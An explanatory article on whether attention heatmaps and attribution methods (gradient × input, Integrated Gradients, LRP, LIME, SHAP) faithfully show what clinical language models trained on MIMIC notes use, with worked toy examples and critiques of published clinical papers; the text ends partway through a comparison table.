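# Post-hoc attention-based explanations of clinical language models and whether they show what the model uses

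## Clinical language models and the explanations attached to them

A clinical language model is a neural network that takes clinical text as input and outputs a diagnosis code, an estimated risk or more text. These models are useful to hospitals because much of what staff know about a patient is written in prose, which is slow to search. The networks are hard to inspect, so developers often publish an explanation with a prediction, such as the patient's note with some words highlighted or a list of medical concepts with a score for each. An explanation can look sensible to a doctor and still be wrong about what the model used to reach its prediction, and most research on the subject is about this problem.

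### Clinical notes and the MIMIC databases

Clinical notes are the free-text accounts that clinicians write when they see patients. They are hard for a computer to process because they contain irrelevant information, misspellings, non-standard abbreviations and a very large medical vocabulary (Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2018, *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*). Most of the experiments use discharge summaries, notes that record why the patient came in, what happened during the stay and what should happen next.

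Most of the experiments also use records from one hospital, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which are available in a family of research databases called MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care). *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard et al., 2016) describes 38,597 adults treated in intensive care there between 2001 and 2012. They had 49,785 hospital admissions, 11.5% of which ended in the patient's death. The database holds their notes, laboratory results and billing codes, and it uses Social Security records to date deaths after discharge. Any researcher can get access after taking a course on protecting human subjects and signing a data use agreement. The current release of its successor, MIMIC-IV, covers about 364,627 people, according to *M3*, a 2026 paper on tools for querying the database. The MIMIC-IV text collection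 contains 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 patients, according to *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard et al., 2023).

Before release, the curators removed names and other identifying details, and in MIMIC-IV they replaced each one with three underscores. A model receives these underscores as input, along with the hospital's section headings and stock phrases. Any of these can become a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data without reflecting the patient's condition. Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, list note templates, separators and repeated boilerplate among the likely shortcuts. They also acknowledge that MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV come from the same institution, so good results on both don't show how well a model would do elsewhere.

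### Coding and outcome prediction

The first of the two main tasks is medical coding. The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) gives a code to each diagnosis and procedure, and hospitals use the codes for billing and statistics. The older version, ICD-9, has over 15,000 codes, and the American versions of ICD-10 have over 140,000 combined. A human coder reads the record and picks the codes that apply. In the MIMIC-III training data of Mullenbach and colleagues, the average discharge summary is 1,485 words long and has about 16 codes, out of nearly 9,000 that occur in the dataset. On average, about 5.5 of the eight codes their model was most confident in for each summary were correct.

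"Right" there means "in agreement with the hospital's coders", who sometimes leave out codes. Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard*, point out that nobody had validated the MIMIC-III codes a second time, and they found the most frequent codes under-assigned by up to 35%. So a model's apparent false positive may be a real diagnosis that the coder missed, and the passage highlighted beside it may be good evidence.

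The other task is outcome prediction. *Expert-guided Clinical Text Augmentation via Query-Based Model Collaboration* (2025) lists the usual versions: whether the patient will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge, whether the patient will die during the stay, and how many days the stay will last. Definitions vary between papers. Mu and Chen predict death within 30 days of discharge, while *ReMedi* (2026) covers death during the next hospital visit and readmission within 15 days. Deaths are also much rarer in Mu and Chen's data, where about 1,830 of 49,832 notes (3.7%) precede a death, than in the *ReMedi* mortality sample, which has 2,701 deaths in 10,000 cases (27%). Because of these differences, scores from the two set-ups are barely comparable.

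It is also much easier to judge whether an explanation is right in coding than in mortality prediction. If a patient has hypertension, somebody has usually written it in the note, and a coder can mark the place. If a patient dies three weeks after discharge, the note contains only signs that this might happen, and two good doctors may pick different ones.

### From a note to a probability

Software first cuts the note into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The layers of the network then recompute every vector in the light of the others, so that the vector for "failure" comes out differently after "heart" than after "renal". For a yes-or-no question the model next condenses these vectors into a single vector *v* for the whole note. It multiplies each entry of *v* by a learned weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

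*z* = *w* · *v* + *b*

The result *z* is the logit, a score that can be any number, positive or negative. A last step, the sigmoid function, squeezes it into a probability between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. A model that ignored the note and gave every patient in Mu and Chen's data the average risk of 3.7% would output a logit of about −3.3. In coding, Mullenbach and colleagues' model repeats the calculation for every code, with separate weights and a separate *v*. It therefore makes thousands of yes-or-no decisions about one summary, and each decision can have its own explanation.

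Many explanations account for the logit rather than the probability. The probability hardly changes near 0 or 1, even when the logit does. Raising the logit from 0 to 1 lifts the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, while raising it from 5 to 6 lifts the probability only from 0.993 to 0.998. A word that added one point to the logit would look important in the first case and negligible in the second if judged by the probability. Mu and Chen score concepts against the logit because their method relies on gradients, and the probability's gradients vanish when the model is confident.

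Two families of model do this work. An encoder of the BERT type, named after Google's 2018 network, takes in a whole stretch of text at once and outputs a vector for each token. Its developers first train it to fill in hidden words in a large amount of text. They then fine-tune it by adding a small output layer like the one above and continuing the training on labelled notes. According to *BioClinical ModernBERT* (2025), Clinical BERT had extra training on MIMIC-III notes between these two stages. Encoders of this generation accept only 512 tokens, about a third of an average discharge summary. Among later encoders, Clinical-Longformer accepts 4,096 tokens and the one in *Clinical ModernBERT* (Lee, Wu and Chiang, 2025) accepts 8,192. When a note is still too long, Mu and Chen cut it into overlapping chunks and combine the results, which adds another step for an explanation to trace back through.

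A generative model, such as those behind chatbots, produces text one token at a time. At each position it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary and picks the next token from the resulting probabilities. It can answer a question about a note without training on that task (zero-shot use), and it can write a reason with the answer, as the *ReMedi* model does. Developers can also fine-tune a generative model to output a single risk estimate, so the boundary between the families is loose. *ClinStructor* (2025) reports doing this for mortality with models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

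Judging by Mu and Chen's comparison, small encoders are still useful for this kind of task, even though larger models are available. The comparison uses the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of deaths that the model catches. GPT-4, a general-purpose model from 2023, scored 0.32 zero-shot in an earlier benchmark on the same data. Ordinary fine-tuned encoders scored between 0.18 and 0.26 at the default alarm threshold, and up to 0.33 after the threshold was tuned. Models newer than GPT-4 may well do better. All of these scores are low, so many of the explanations attached to such models explain incorrect predictions.

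### What people want from an explanation

*An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records* (Edin, Borgholt and colleagues, 2024) describes medical coders as sifting through thousands of words to choose among 140,000 codes. If a model only suggests a code, the coder must still find the supporting passage before accepting it, which limits the time saved. Highlighting the right sentence solves this problem even if the model did not use that sentence to reach the code, because the coder checks the sentence rather than the model.

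A doctor who receives a warning that a patient is likely to die has no sentence to verify, only a score. The doctor needs to know whether that score rests on signs of the patient's decline or on something incidental. Mu and Chen observe that clinicians cannot justify escalating life support or starting palliative care based on an opaque alert. A highlight that looks medically sound but is unrelated to the score is worse than no highlight, because it gives the doctor an unjustified reason to trust the score.

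Developers looking for errors need explanations that show what the model relies on, even if that is a row of underscores or a section heading. A method that leaves these out in favour of medical terms would please clinical coders but hide the fault that developers need to fix.

### Post-hoc explanations and their properties

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a prediction produced after the model is trained, without changing the model. The alternative is a model that is interpretable by design, whose developers build the explanation into the computation itself, for example by forcing every prediction to pass through a layer of named concepts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, give the standard complaint against the post-hoc approach: ordinary training rewards correct predictions and nothing else, so there is no guarantee that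 the structure an explanation assumes exists in the model at all. (They are promoting a model of the other sort, and have an interest in the argument.)

Researchers disagree about where the line falls, mainly over attention weights, the numbers that set how much each token's vector enters a weighted average inside many of these networks. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *From Explainable to Interpretable Deep Learning for Natural Language Processing in Healthcare*, reviewed 42 papers from 2018 to 2022, found attention to be the most widely used technique, and classed it under interpretable models. That classification seems too generous. The weights are part of the model's computation, but the person who draws the highlights later adds the claim that a large weight marks a reason for the prediction, and ordinary training does nothing to make that claim true. An attention map drawn from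 a finished model is therefore post-hoc by the definition above, as is a map of attribution scores, which assign each token or concept a share in the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, advise treating "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs verifying like any other.

Jacovi and Goldberg also distinguished two properties that earlier work had often conflated. **Plausibility** is how convincing an explanation is to a human reader. Researchers usually measure it by agreement with experts. Mullenbach and colleagues had a physician rate how informative highlighted snippets were, while Edin and colleagues measured how much the highlights overlapped with passages that annotators had marked as evidence for each code. **Faithfulness** is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its prediction. Human raters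 cannot measure it because, as Jacovi and Goldberg remark, people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Researchers have to test the model itself, for instance by deleting the highlighted words and measuring how much the prediction changes. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the network leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

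They invent a system whose explanations are useful but have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. The system highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. The highlights for correct answers look more plausible, so users come to trust those answers and soon do better with the system than without it.

The third property is **stability** under retraining, or how similar the explanations of one input stay when the model is trained again with a different random seed. The seed is the number that sets the network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. Two runs can be equally accurate and still produce contradictory explanations of the same note. The contradiction alone doesn't show that either explanation is unfaithful, because the two networks may have reached the same answer in different ways.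 But each explanation describes only one training run and is not a finding about the patient or the disease.

Post-hoc explanations of clinical models face objections of coincidence, unfaithfulness and instability. The coincidence objection is that the highlighted words or concepts match medical knowledge for some reason other than the model having used it, so their plausibility is not evidence of how the model works. The unfaithfulness objection is more direct. It holds that the highlighted words did not produce the prediction, regardless of what a doctor thinks of them. The instability objection is that a different random seed would have highlighted different words for the same note and the same prediction.

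## What an attention weight measures

Most highlights in clinical papers come from attention weights. The logit formula, *z* = *w* · *v* + *b*, uses a single vector *v* for the whole note, but the encoder outputs a vector for every token. Attention pooling computes *v* as a weighted average of the token vectors, and the attention weights are the weights in that average. A heatmap colours each word by its weight, on the assumption that a heavily weighted word was important to the prediction.

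### From scores to a logit

Call the token vectors *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on. The network first gives each one a score. In the simplest version, the score is the dot product of the token's vector with a learned query vector *q*:

*s*ᵢ = *q* · *h*ᵢ

Lovelace, Hurley and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Prediction of Adverse Outcomes Using Clinical Notes*, use this version and divide each score by the square root of the vector length, which stops long vectors from producing extreme scores. Additive attention puts a small network in place of the single multiplication:

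*s*ᵢ = *u* · tanh(*W h*ᵢ)

Here *W* is a learned matrix, *u* is a learned vector, and tanh maps each entry to a value between −1 and 1. In both versions, training adjusts the learned numbers only to improve the prediction.

The softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

*α*ᵢ = e^(*s*ᵢ) / (e^(*s*₁) + e^(*s*₂) + …)

The weights are positive and sum to one, so a word's weight depends on the rest of the note. The same word with the same score gets a smaller weight in a longer note. Within a note, a token whose score is 1.1 higher than another's gets about three times the weight. A heatmap of the weights always has a darkest word, even if the note contains no evidence for the prediction.

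The last steps are the average and the logit:

*v* = *α*₁*h*₁ + *α*₂*h*₂ + …

*z* = *α*₁(*w* · *h*₁) + *α*₂(*w* · *h*₂) + … + *b*

Substituting the average into the logit formula gives the second line. Ignoring the constant *b*, *w* · *h*ᵢ is the logit that a token's vector would give alone. Each token therefore contributes its weight multiplied by its own logit, and an attention heatmap shows only the weight.

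### A toy note with three tokens

Suppose a note consists of "sepsis", "intubated" and a template separator, such as a row of underscores. The model predicts death, and *b* is 0. The scores are 0, 0 and 1.1, which give these weights:

| Token | Attention weight | Logit from its vector alone | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sepsis" | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| "intubated" | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 |
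| separator | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| whole note | 1.0 | | 1.0 |

The logit is 1.0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73. On a heatmap, the separator would be three times as dark as "sepsis" or "intubated", yet it contributes nothing directly to the logit. The two words would have the same shade, although "sepsis" contributes 50% more than "intubated".

Attention weights are never negative, so they also can't show whether a token raised or lowered the output. If the separator's vector alone gave a logit of −1, it would contribute −0.6 and lower the total to 0.4. The heatmap would look the same, and a doctor would probably take the darkest token as the reason for the alarm, even though it counted most strongly against it.

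The separator affects the logit indirectly because it takes up weight that the clinical words would otherwise share, and methods that delete tokens detect this effect. Other weights, such as 1/3, 0 and 2/3, would also give a logit of 1.0, and critics of attention-based explanations have emphasized such alternatives.

### Separate weights for each code

Different ICD codes usually have different evidence, so Mullenbach and colleagues gave their model, CAML, a separate set of attention weights for each code. CAML first runs a convolution over the summary, sliding a fixed-width window along the text and computing a vector at each position from the words inside. It then takes the dot product of each code's own query vector with the vector at every position, applies softmax to get the weights, and averages the position vectors with those weights to get that code's *v*.

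An average MIMIC-III summary has about 13 million attention weights. The weights for each code sum to one, even for the thousands of codes that the patient doesn't have. *An Explainable CNN Approach for Medical Codes Prediction from Clinical Text* (2021), which reuses the mechanism, describes the weights for a code as a distribution of importance over "locations in the document". "Locations" is more accurate than "words" because the vector at each location comes from several neighbouring words.

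Later models put the same mechanism on top of a transformer, the type of network that BERT belongs to. Liu, Perez-Concha and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Label-wise Attention Transformer Model for Explainable ICD Coding*, cut each summary into ten chunks of 510 tokens. For each code, additive attention averages the tokens within each chunk, and a second round of attention averages the chunks. To get a token's weight in the whole document, they multiply its weight in the chunk by the chunk's weight. A token with weight 0.5 in a chunk with weight 0.1 ends up with 0.05, while a token with weight 0.1 in a chunk with weight 0.8 ends up with 0.08. The product is exactly the token's weight in the final average, because a weighted average of the chunk averages is also a weighted average of the token vectors.

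The weights clearly matter to this model's accuracy. When Liu and colleagues replaced the attention over chunks with a plain average, the F1 score averaged over codes fell from 69.0 to 56.3 out of 100. But weights that are useful to the model may not be a good guide for a reader. In their examples, the highlights for acidosis fell on "metabolic acidosis", but they concede that the highlighted text explained nothing for a tube-feeding code that the model predicted correctly. They call the heatmaps a *potential* tool for checking whether a prediction looks reasonable, which is fair because they did not test whether the highlighted words produced the predictions.

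Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Deep Contextualized Language Model for International Classification of Diseases*, added per-code attention to a model trained on Taiwanese discharge notes. F1 fell slightly, from 0.813 to 0.804, and they considered the explanations worth the loss. As evidence they show two heatmaps, in which "hyperlipidemia" is dark for the hyperlipidemia code and "coronary artery" is dark for a code for coronary disease. However, they had set each code's starting query from the text of its official definition, so one would roughly expect a code's name to match the same words in the note, though later training could have changed this.

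### Self-attention and mixed vectors

A transformer also uses attention inside the encoder, where it updates the token vectors. *ClinicalBERT* (Huang, Altosaar and Ranganath, 2020) describes the mechanism in a network that predicts readmission within 30 days. Each layer multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to make a query, a key and a value. To update the vector for "failure", the layer takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token in the text, scales the results and applies softmax to get the attention weights. It then uses these weights to average the values. This is called self-attention because the queries, keys and values all come from the same text.

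A single attention mechanism is called a head. ClinicalBERT has 12 heads in each of 12 layers, 144 in total, and every head has a weight for each pair of tokens. For a full input of 512 tokens, that makes about 38 million weights. Each layer also adds each token's incoming vector to the attention output (the residual connection), then passes the result through a small network that has no attention weights.

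ClinicalBERT puts a special classification token in front of the text and uses the final vector at that position as *v*. It has no attention pooling at the end, so no single row of attention weights divides the logit among the words as the toy table does.

Even in a model that ends with attention pooling, self-attention is a second reason the heatmap can differ from what the prediction depends on, because each vector leaving the encoder already contains information from other words. Suppose the toy model has a self-attention layer before the pooling step, and this layer fills half of the separator's vector with the vector for "sepsis" and leaves the other two tokens unchanged. The separator's vector alone would now give a logit of 1.5. With the same pooling weights as before, it contributes 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9, and the total rises to 1.9. All of that 0.9 comes from "sepsis", which now accounts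 for 1.5 of the 1.9, but the heatmap still shows its weight as 0.2.

This version of the toy note produces the same heatmap as the first, although the separator contributed nothing in the first and contributes the most of the three tokens in this one. An attention weight applies to a position, not to the word printed there. A dark comma or underscore is therefore hard to interpret, and deleting such marks from the heatmap as noise could hide something the model uses. Chen, He and colleagues found that leaving punctuation and Chinese characters in the mostly English notes raised their model's F1 from 0.7875 to 0.8120. Liu and colleagues remove underscores and anything else without letters before training, so their heatmaps cannot show a separator.

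How much each vector mixes information from different words depends on the network. In Lovelace and colleagues' model, each convolution covers one, two or three words, so an attention weight applies to a short phrase that a reader can see. In a transformer, the vector at any position can include information from the whole chunk of text.

### How a heatmap gets made

Giving each word one colour means reducing millions of self-attention weights to a few hundred. The designer first picks a layer. The last layer is closest to the prediction, but its vectors also mix the most information from other tokens. The designer then picks one head or averages several. Averaging treats all heads as equally important to the prediction, and it can hide a strong pattern: if one head of twelve gives a word a weight of 0.9 and the others each give it 0.01, the average is 0.08. The designer also chooses a row,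 because each token has its own set of weights over the others. The classification token's row is the natural choice for a model like ClinicalBERT, but papers also show the rows for ordinary words.

A word's attention weight also depends on how the tokenizer splits the word and how the weights of the pieces are combined. Chen, He and colleagues note that the vocabularies of ClinicalBERT and two similar models split "lymphoma" into three tokens, while PubMedBERT, which takes its vocabulary from medical abstracts, keeps it whole. If each of the three pieces has a weight of 0.05, adding them gives the word 0.15, and averaging them gives 0.05. Liu and colleagues add the weights and then rescale the results, which tends to favour long and unusual words. Many medical terms are long and unusual, so the tokenizer may be part of the reason a heatmap highlights them.

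Attention rollout is an attempt to deal with the mixing between layers. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced it as a way to trace information from the upper layers back to the input tokens. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) gives the usual recipe. For each layer, average the attention matrices of all heads to get *Ā*, then mix in the identity matrix *I* to represent the residual connection:

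*Â* = 0.5 *Ā* + 0.5 *I*

Rollout multiplies these matrices together through the layers to estimate how much each input token feeds into each final position. In the second version of the toy note, the separator's position takes half its content from "sepsis" and half from itself. Combining this with the pooling weights gives "sepsis" 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5, "intubated" 0.2 and the separator 0.3. This is an improvement because "sepsis" now ranks first. But the separator still ranks above "intubated", even though its own content adds nothing to the logit, because rollout tracks the attention weights and does not account for what the vectors contain.

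The survey *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) points out that rollout assumes the layers combine tokens linearly in proportion to attention. It also reports that rollout agrees better than raw attention with importance scores from gradient methods, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) specifies that "influence" in its results means influence within the rollout calculation, not the exact evolution of the network's vectors. The fixed half-and-half split is also a convention, and a real layer may keep much more or less of the incoming vector.

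A bigger problem for medical coding is that rollout doesn't depend on which class the model predicts, a property noted in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*. A transformer that predicts all its codes from the classification token would therefore have only one rollout map per note, so the explanation for "sepsis" would be identical to the one for "hypertension". Per-code attention avoids this problem because each code has its own weights.

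Rollout also works poorly on generative models. When *AtMan* (2023) adapted it to one, the weight concentrated on the last two patches of the input image, possibly because each position in such a model can draw only on earlier positions. On questions about text passages, rollout scored 23.1 for mean average precision, a measure of how well highlights match the labelled answer, against 73.7 for the paper's own method. The comparison comes from the rival method's developers, and rollout was not designed for generative models.

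### What clinical papers have claimed

In the ClinicalBERT paper, Huang, Altosaar and Ranganath state that a high attention weight between two tokens means that their interaction predicts readmission. Their evidence is a picture of one of the model's 144 attention heads, applied to one sentence about a man with heart failure and sepsis that they wrote to resemble a MIMIC-III note. This head gave high weights to "chronic" and "acute" whichever word supplied the query. They add that "chronic" is intuitively a predictor of readmission.

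The picture shows that the head has this pattern, but not that the pattern affects the readmission score. The ClinicalBERT paper did not test for an effect by masking "chronic" or switching off the head. It also did not check whether the head already had this pattern before fine-tuning, when the network had only learned to fill in missing words and judge whether sentences were consecutive. With 144 heads to choose from, finding one that favours a medically sensible word is not very surprising. ClinicalBERT also splits a patient's notes into pieces and combines the highest and average probabilities across them, so even a perfect explanation of one piece would cover only part of the patient's score.

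Lovelace and colleagues make the most ambitious claim, that their 2019 model for predicting readmission and mortality is "consistently attending to clinically meaningful portions of the narrative". They trained it on 45,260 intensive care stays and drew word clouds for single patients and for groups. A patient's cloud shows the ten phrases with the highest attention weights. The group cloud covers the 5% of patients at highest risk and adds up the weights of phrases that ranked in the top three for any of them. The readmission clouds featured liver disease, heart disease and phrases like "multiple admissions". The mortality clouds featured cancer and end-of-life care, including "cmo" ("comfort measures only"). They admit that death is an obvious prediction for a patient already on comfort care.

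Their network is much better suited to this kind of explanation than ClinicalBERT. It has short windows and a single attention step just before the output, and they chose a convolutional design partly because earlier experiments had found attention more trustworthy in simple encoders. But they judged the phrases meaningful from their own reading of the clouds, which checks only plausibility. They describe clouds only for high-risk patients, so a reader cannot tell whether "liver disease" also gets a high weight in patients with a low predicted risk. They ran no removal test. They could also have multiplied each weight by *w* · *h*ᵢ, as in the toy table, to see whether a phrase raised or lowered the predicted risk. In their model this needs no approximation and takes almost no computing time.

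In *Domain-Specific Pretraining of NorDeClin-Bidirectional Encoder Representations From Transformers*, Ngo, Tejedor Hernández and colleagues (2025) built two models and trained them on discharge summaries from a hospital in Tromsø to assign codes for digestive diseases. They chose attention over two established attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, because it takes less computation and because they regard it as "a direct window into the model's decision-making process". They combined the weights from all layers and heads (144 heads in the smaller model and 384 in the larger) and displayed the result for one synthetic text that they had generated with ChatGPT.

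In the smaller model the weights were spread "relatively uniformly", with higher values on the Norwegian words for diarrhoea, bleeding and Crohn's disease. Ngo and colleagues take the even spread as a sign that the model understands the context comprehensively. This is weak evidence, because an average over 144 heads would probably look fairly even whatever the model had learned. The larger model's map was slightly more concentrated, which they connect to its better accuracy, again from a single text. They did not test whether the highlighted words affected the predicted code. The map also can't show why the model chose one digestive disease over another, because the self-attention weights are the same for every code.

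Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Classifying American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status*, fine-tuned LLaMA-3, a generative model with 8 billion parameters, to grade how ill patients are before surgery. The grades ran from class I, a healthy patient, to class V, a patient not expected to survive without the operation. They left out class VI, which is for brain-dead patients. They averaged the attention weights across the heads of the final layer, merged the word pieces between spaces, and ranked the 30 phrases that received the most attention from the final output token. For one patient in class III, these included "cirrhosis", "nonhealing", "diabetes" and "72-year-old". They also give examples for classes II and IV.

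By the final layer of a generative model, each position can contain information from everything before it, so the weight on "diabetes" may also reflect the text that precedes the word. The developers had converted laboratory values into words such as "anemia" before the model received them, so their rules supplied some of the medical vocabulary. Some tokens with high attention were nonspecific or administrative. Chen, Ruan and colleagues write at one point that the maps "confirm" a focus that mirrors clinical reasoning, but their evidence supports only their more cautious conclusion that the maps are exploratory and may reflect statistical correlations rather than clinical reasoning.

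The same paper has better evidence than its attention heatmaps about what the model uses. When Chen, Ruan and colleagues left out the planned type of anaesthesia, the F1 score fell from 0.780 to 0.734. They suspected that the plan might reveal the answer, since anaesthetists choose it partly based on how ill they think the patient is. The terms they report from the heatmaps are mostly diseases, abnormal findings and age, so someone who saw only the heatmaps would have had little reason to suspect the plan.

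## What an attribution score measures

Attribution methods give each token a positive or negative score for one chosen output, so the same word can count towards sepsis and against hypertension. Attention weights can't show whether a token raised or lowered the prediction, and in many models they are the same for every diagnosis. The best-known attribution methods are gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), deletion, LIME and SHAP. These methods often disagree about the same note, even when implemented correctly, because a word can be important in several senses.

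### Sensitivity, contribution and removal

A token's sensitivity is how fast the output changes when the token's vector changes slightly. Its contribution is its share of the output, and all the tokens' contributions should add up to the total. Its removal effect is the difference between the output with and without the token.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a savings plan with two investments, whose value after ten years is 1.05*x*₁ + 10*x*₂, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the amounts invested. The sensitivities are 1.05 and 10, so an extra euro adds far more to the plan's value if it goes into the second investment. But a saver who put €1,000 in the first and €10 in the second would get €1,050 from the first and only €100 from the second. In this linear example, removing an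 investment lowers the total by exactly the amount it contributed. This doesn't hold for a network with attention, because removing one token changes the weights of all the others.

In the toy note, "sepsis", "intubated" and the separator have attention weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 and logits of 3, 2 and 0, so the weighted total is 1.0. Suppose a small change to one token's vector raises that token's logit by 0.1 and leaves its attention score unchanged. The total rises by 0.06 if the token is the separator and by 0.02 if it is either word. The attention weight is therefore a kind of sensitivity, and by that measure the separator is the most important token in the note, even though its direct contribution to the total is zero.

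### Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients

The gradient of the logit with respect to a token's vector lists how fast the logit changes with each entry of the vector. Gradient × input multiplies the two together:

*R*ᵢ = *h*ᵢ · ∂*z*/∂*h*ᵢ

A token's gradient-times-input score is what the token would contribute if the model were linear, with the slope it has at the note being explained. One forward and one backward pass give the scores for every token, so the method takes little compute.

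In the toy note, the attribution scores are 0.6 for "sepsis", 0.4 for "intubated" and −0.66 for the separator. The separator's score comes entirely from the softmax. Enlarging its vector slightly would raise its attention score and take weight away from the two words. The three attribution scores add up to 0.34, not 1.0, so they are not shares of the logit. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) traces this failure to attention heads and to layer normalization, a step that rescales each vector.

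Gradients are also zero where the model's output is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example *f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. As *x* increases from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, then stays there. The gradient at *x* = 2 is therefore zero, so *x* gets a score of zero even though the output depended on it. In a note with plenty of evidence for sepsis, each piece of evidence could score near zero for the same reason.

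Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline input *h*′ that represents the absence of information and moves in a straight line to the real input. It averages the gradient along the way:

*R*ᵢ = (*h*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂*z*/∂*h*ᵢ (*h*′ + *t*(*h* − *h*′)) d*t*

The scores always add up to the output for the note minus the output for the baseline, a property called completeness. The method divides that difference among the tokens, assuming that all of them grow from the baseline together. Software approximates the integral by adding up gradients at a series of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5% of the correct total, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to check the sum and add points if it is off.

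With zero vectors as the baseline, the tokens in the toy note score 0.80, 0.54 and −0.34, which add up to 1.0. Both words score higher than with gradient × input because the path begins with equal attention weights of one third, and the separator's weight rises only gradually to 0.6.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP starts with the logit and works backwards through the network. At each layer it divides the relevance of every unit among the units that fed into it, in proportion to how much each one supplied. If unit *i* sends the amount *a*ᵢⱼ to unit *j*, the basic rule is:

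*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*a*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *a*ₖⱼ) *R*ⱼ

The epsilon rule of layer-wise relevance propagation adds a tiny number to the denominator to prevent division by zero. Ancona and colleagues proved that this rule gives the same scores as gradient × input in a network whose only nonlinear steps are ReLUs, so agreement between the two methods on such a network doesn't independently confirm either.

Transformers need special rules because of their attention heads. The rule in *XAI for Transformers* treats the attention weights as constants and passes relevance back only through the vectors they average. In the toy note this gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0, the same contributions we get by multiplying each weight by its token's logit. The method explains how the model used the vectors given the attention weights, but not why the weights had those values. A developer who suspected that separators were drawing attention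 away from clinical words couldn't use these scores to check.

Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different scores to two networks that produce the same output for every input. This is a serious defect if the explanation is meant to describe how the output depends on the input. It seems more acceptable if the explanation is meant to describe the internal computation, since the two networks may compute their answers differently.

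### Deletion, LIME and SHAP

Other methods need no access to the inside of the model. The simplest is deletion, also known as occlusion or leave-one-out:

*R*ᵢ = *z*(note) − *z*(note without token *i*)

Deleting a token from the toy note means recalculating the attention weights so that they still sum to one. Without "sepsis", the weights are 0.25 for "intubated" and 0.75 for the separator, and the logit falls from 1 to 0.5. Without "intubated", it falls from 1 to 0.75. Without the separator, each word gets a weight of 0.5, and the logit rises from 1 to 2.5. Removing the separator has the largest effect, even though it contributes nothing directly to the logit, because it was taking attention weight from the two words.

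LIME deletes many words at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, generate random copies of a text with different words missing and run the classifier on each copy. They then fit a linear model *g* that predicts the classifier's output *f* from which words are present, by minimizing

Σ *π*(*m*) (*f*(*m*) − *g*(*m*))²

over the masked copies *m*. The weight *π*(*m*) is larger for copies that resemble the original. The coefficients of *g* are the scores, and LIME keeps only a small number of words so that a person can read the result. A coefficient is roughly the average effect of having a word present while other words come and go.

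If the classifier is strongly nonlinear even for texts close to the original, no linear model will fit it well. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user. LIME can be very useful for finding shortcuts. They applied it to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, and it highlighted the header words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

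SHAP uses a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. For a note with *M* tokens, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define the score of token *i* as

*φ*ᵢ = Σ_S [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [*f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*)]

where *S* runs over every set of tokens that leaves out *i*. This is the same as adding the tokens in every possible order, recording how much the output changes when *i* arrives, and averaging the changes.

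Suppose the empty toy note has a logit of 0. Adding "sepsis" first raises the logit to 3. Adding the separator next lowers it to 0.75, a change of −2.25, and adding "intubated" last raises it to 1.0. If the separator is added first, the logit doesn't change. Averaging each change over all six orders gives Shapley values of 1.375 for "sepsis", 0.75 for "intubated" and −1.125 for the separator, which add up to 1.0.

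Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only scores of this additive type that meet three conditions. The scores must add up to the output, missing features must get zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to the output as before in every combination. They also show that LIME gives Shapley values when it is fitted with a particular set of weights, a version they call Kernel SHAP. However, the proof takes the outputs for incomplete notes as given and doesn't cover how to get them from a real model.

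### One note, several correct answers

All the scores below come from the same note and model. The LIME scores come from a fit that weights all eight subsets of the tokens equally and includes a constant term.

| Method | "sepsis" | "intubated" | Separator | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.66 | 0.34 |
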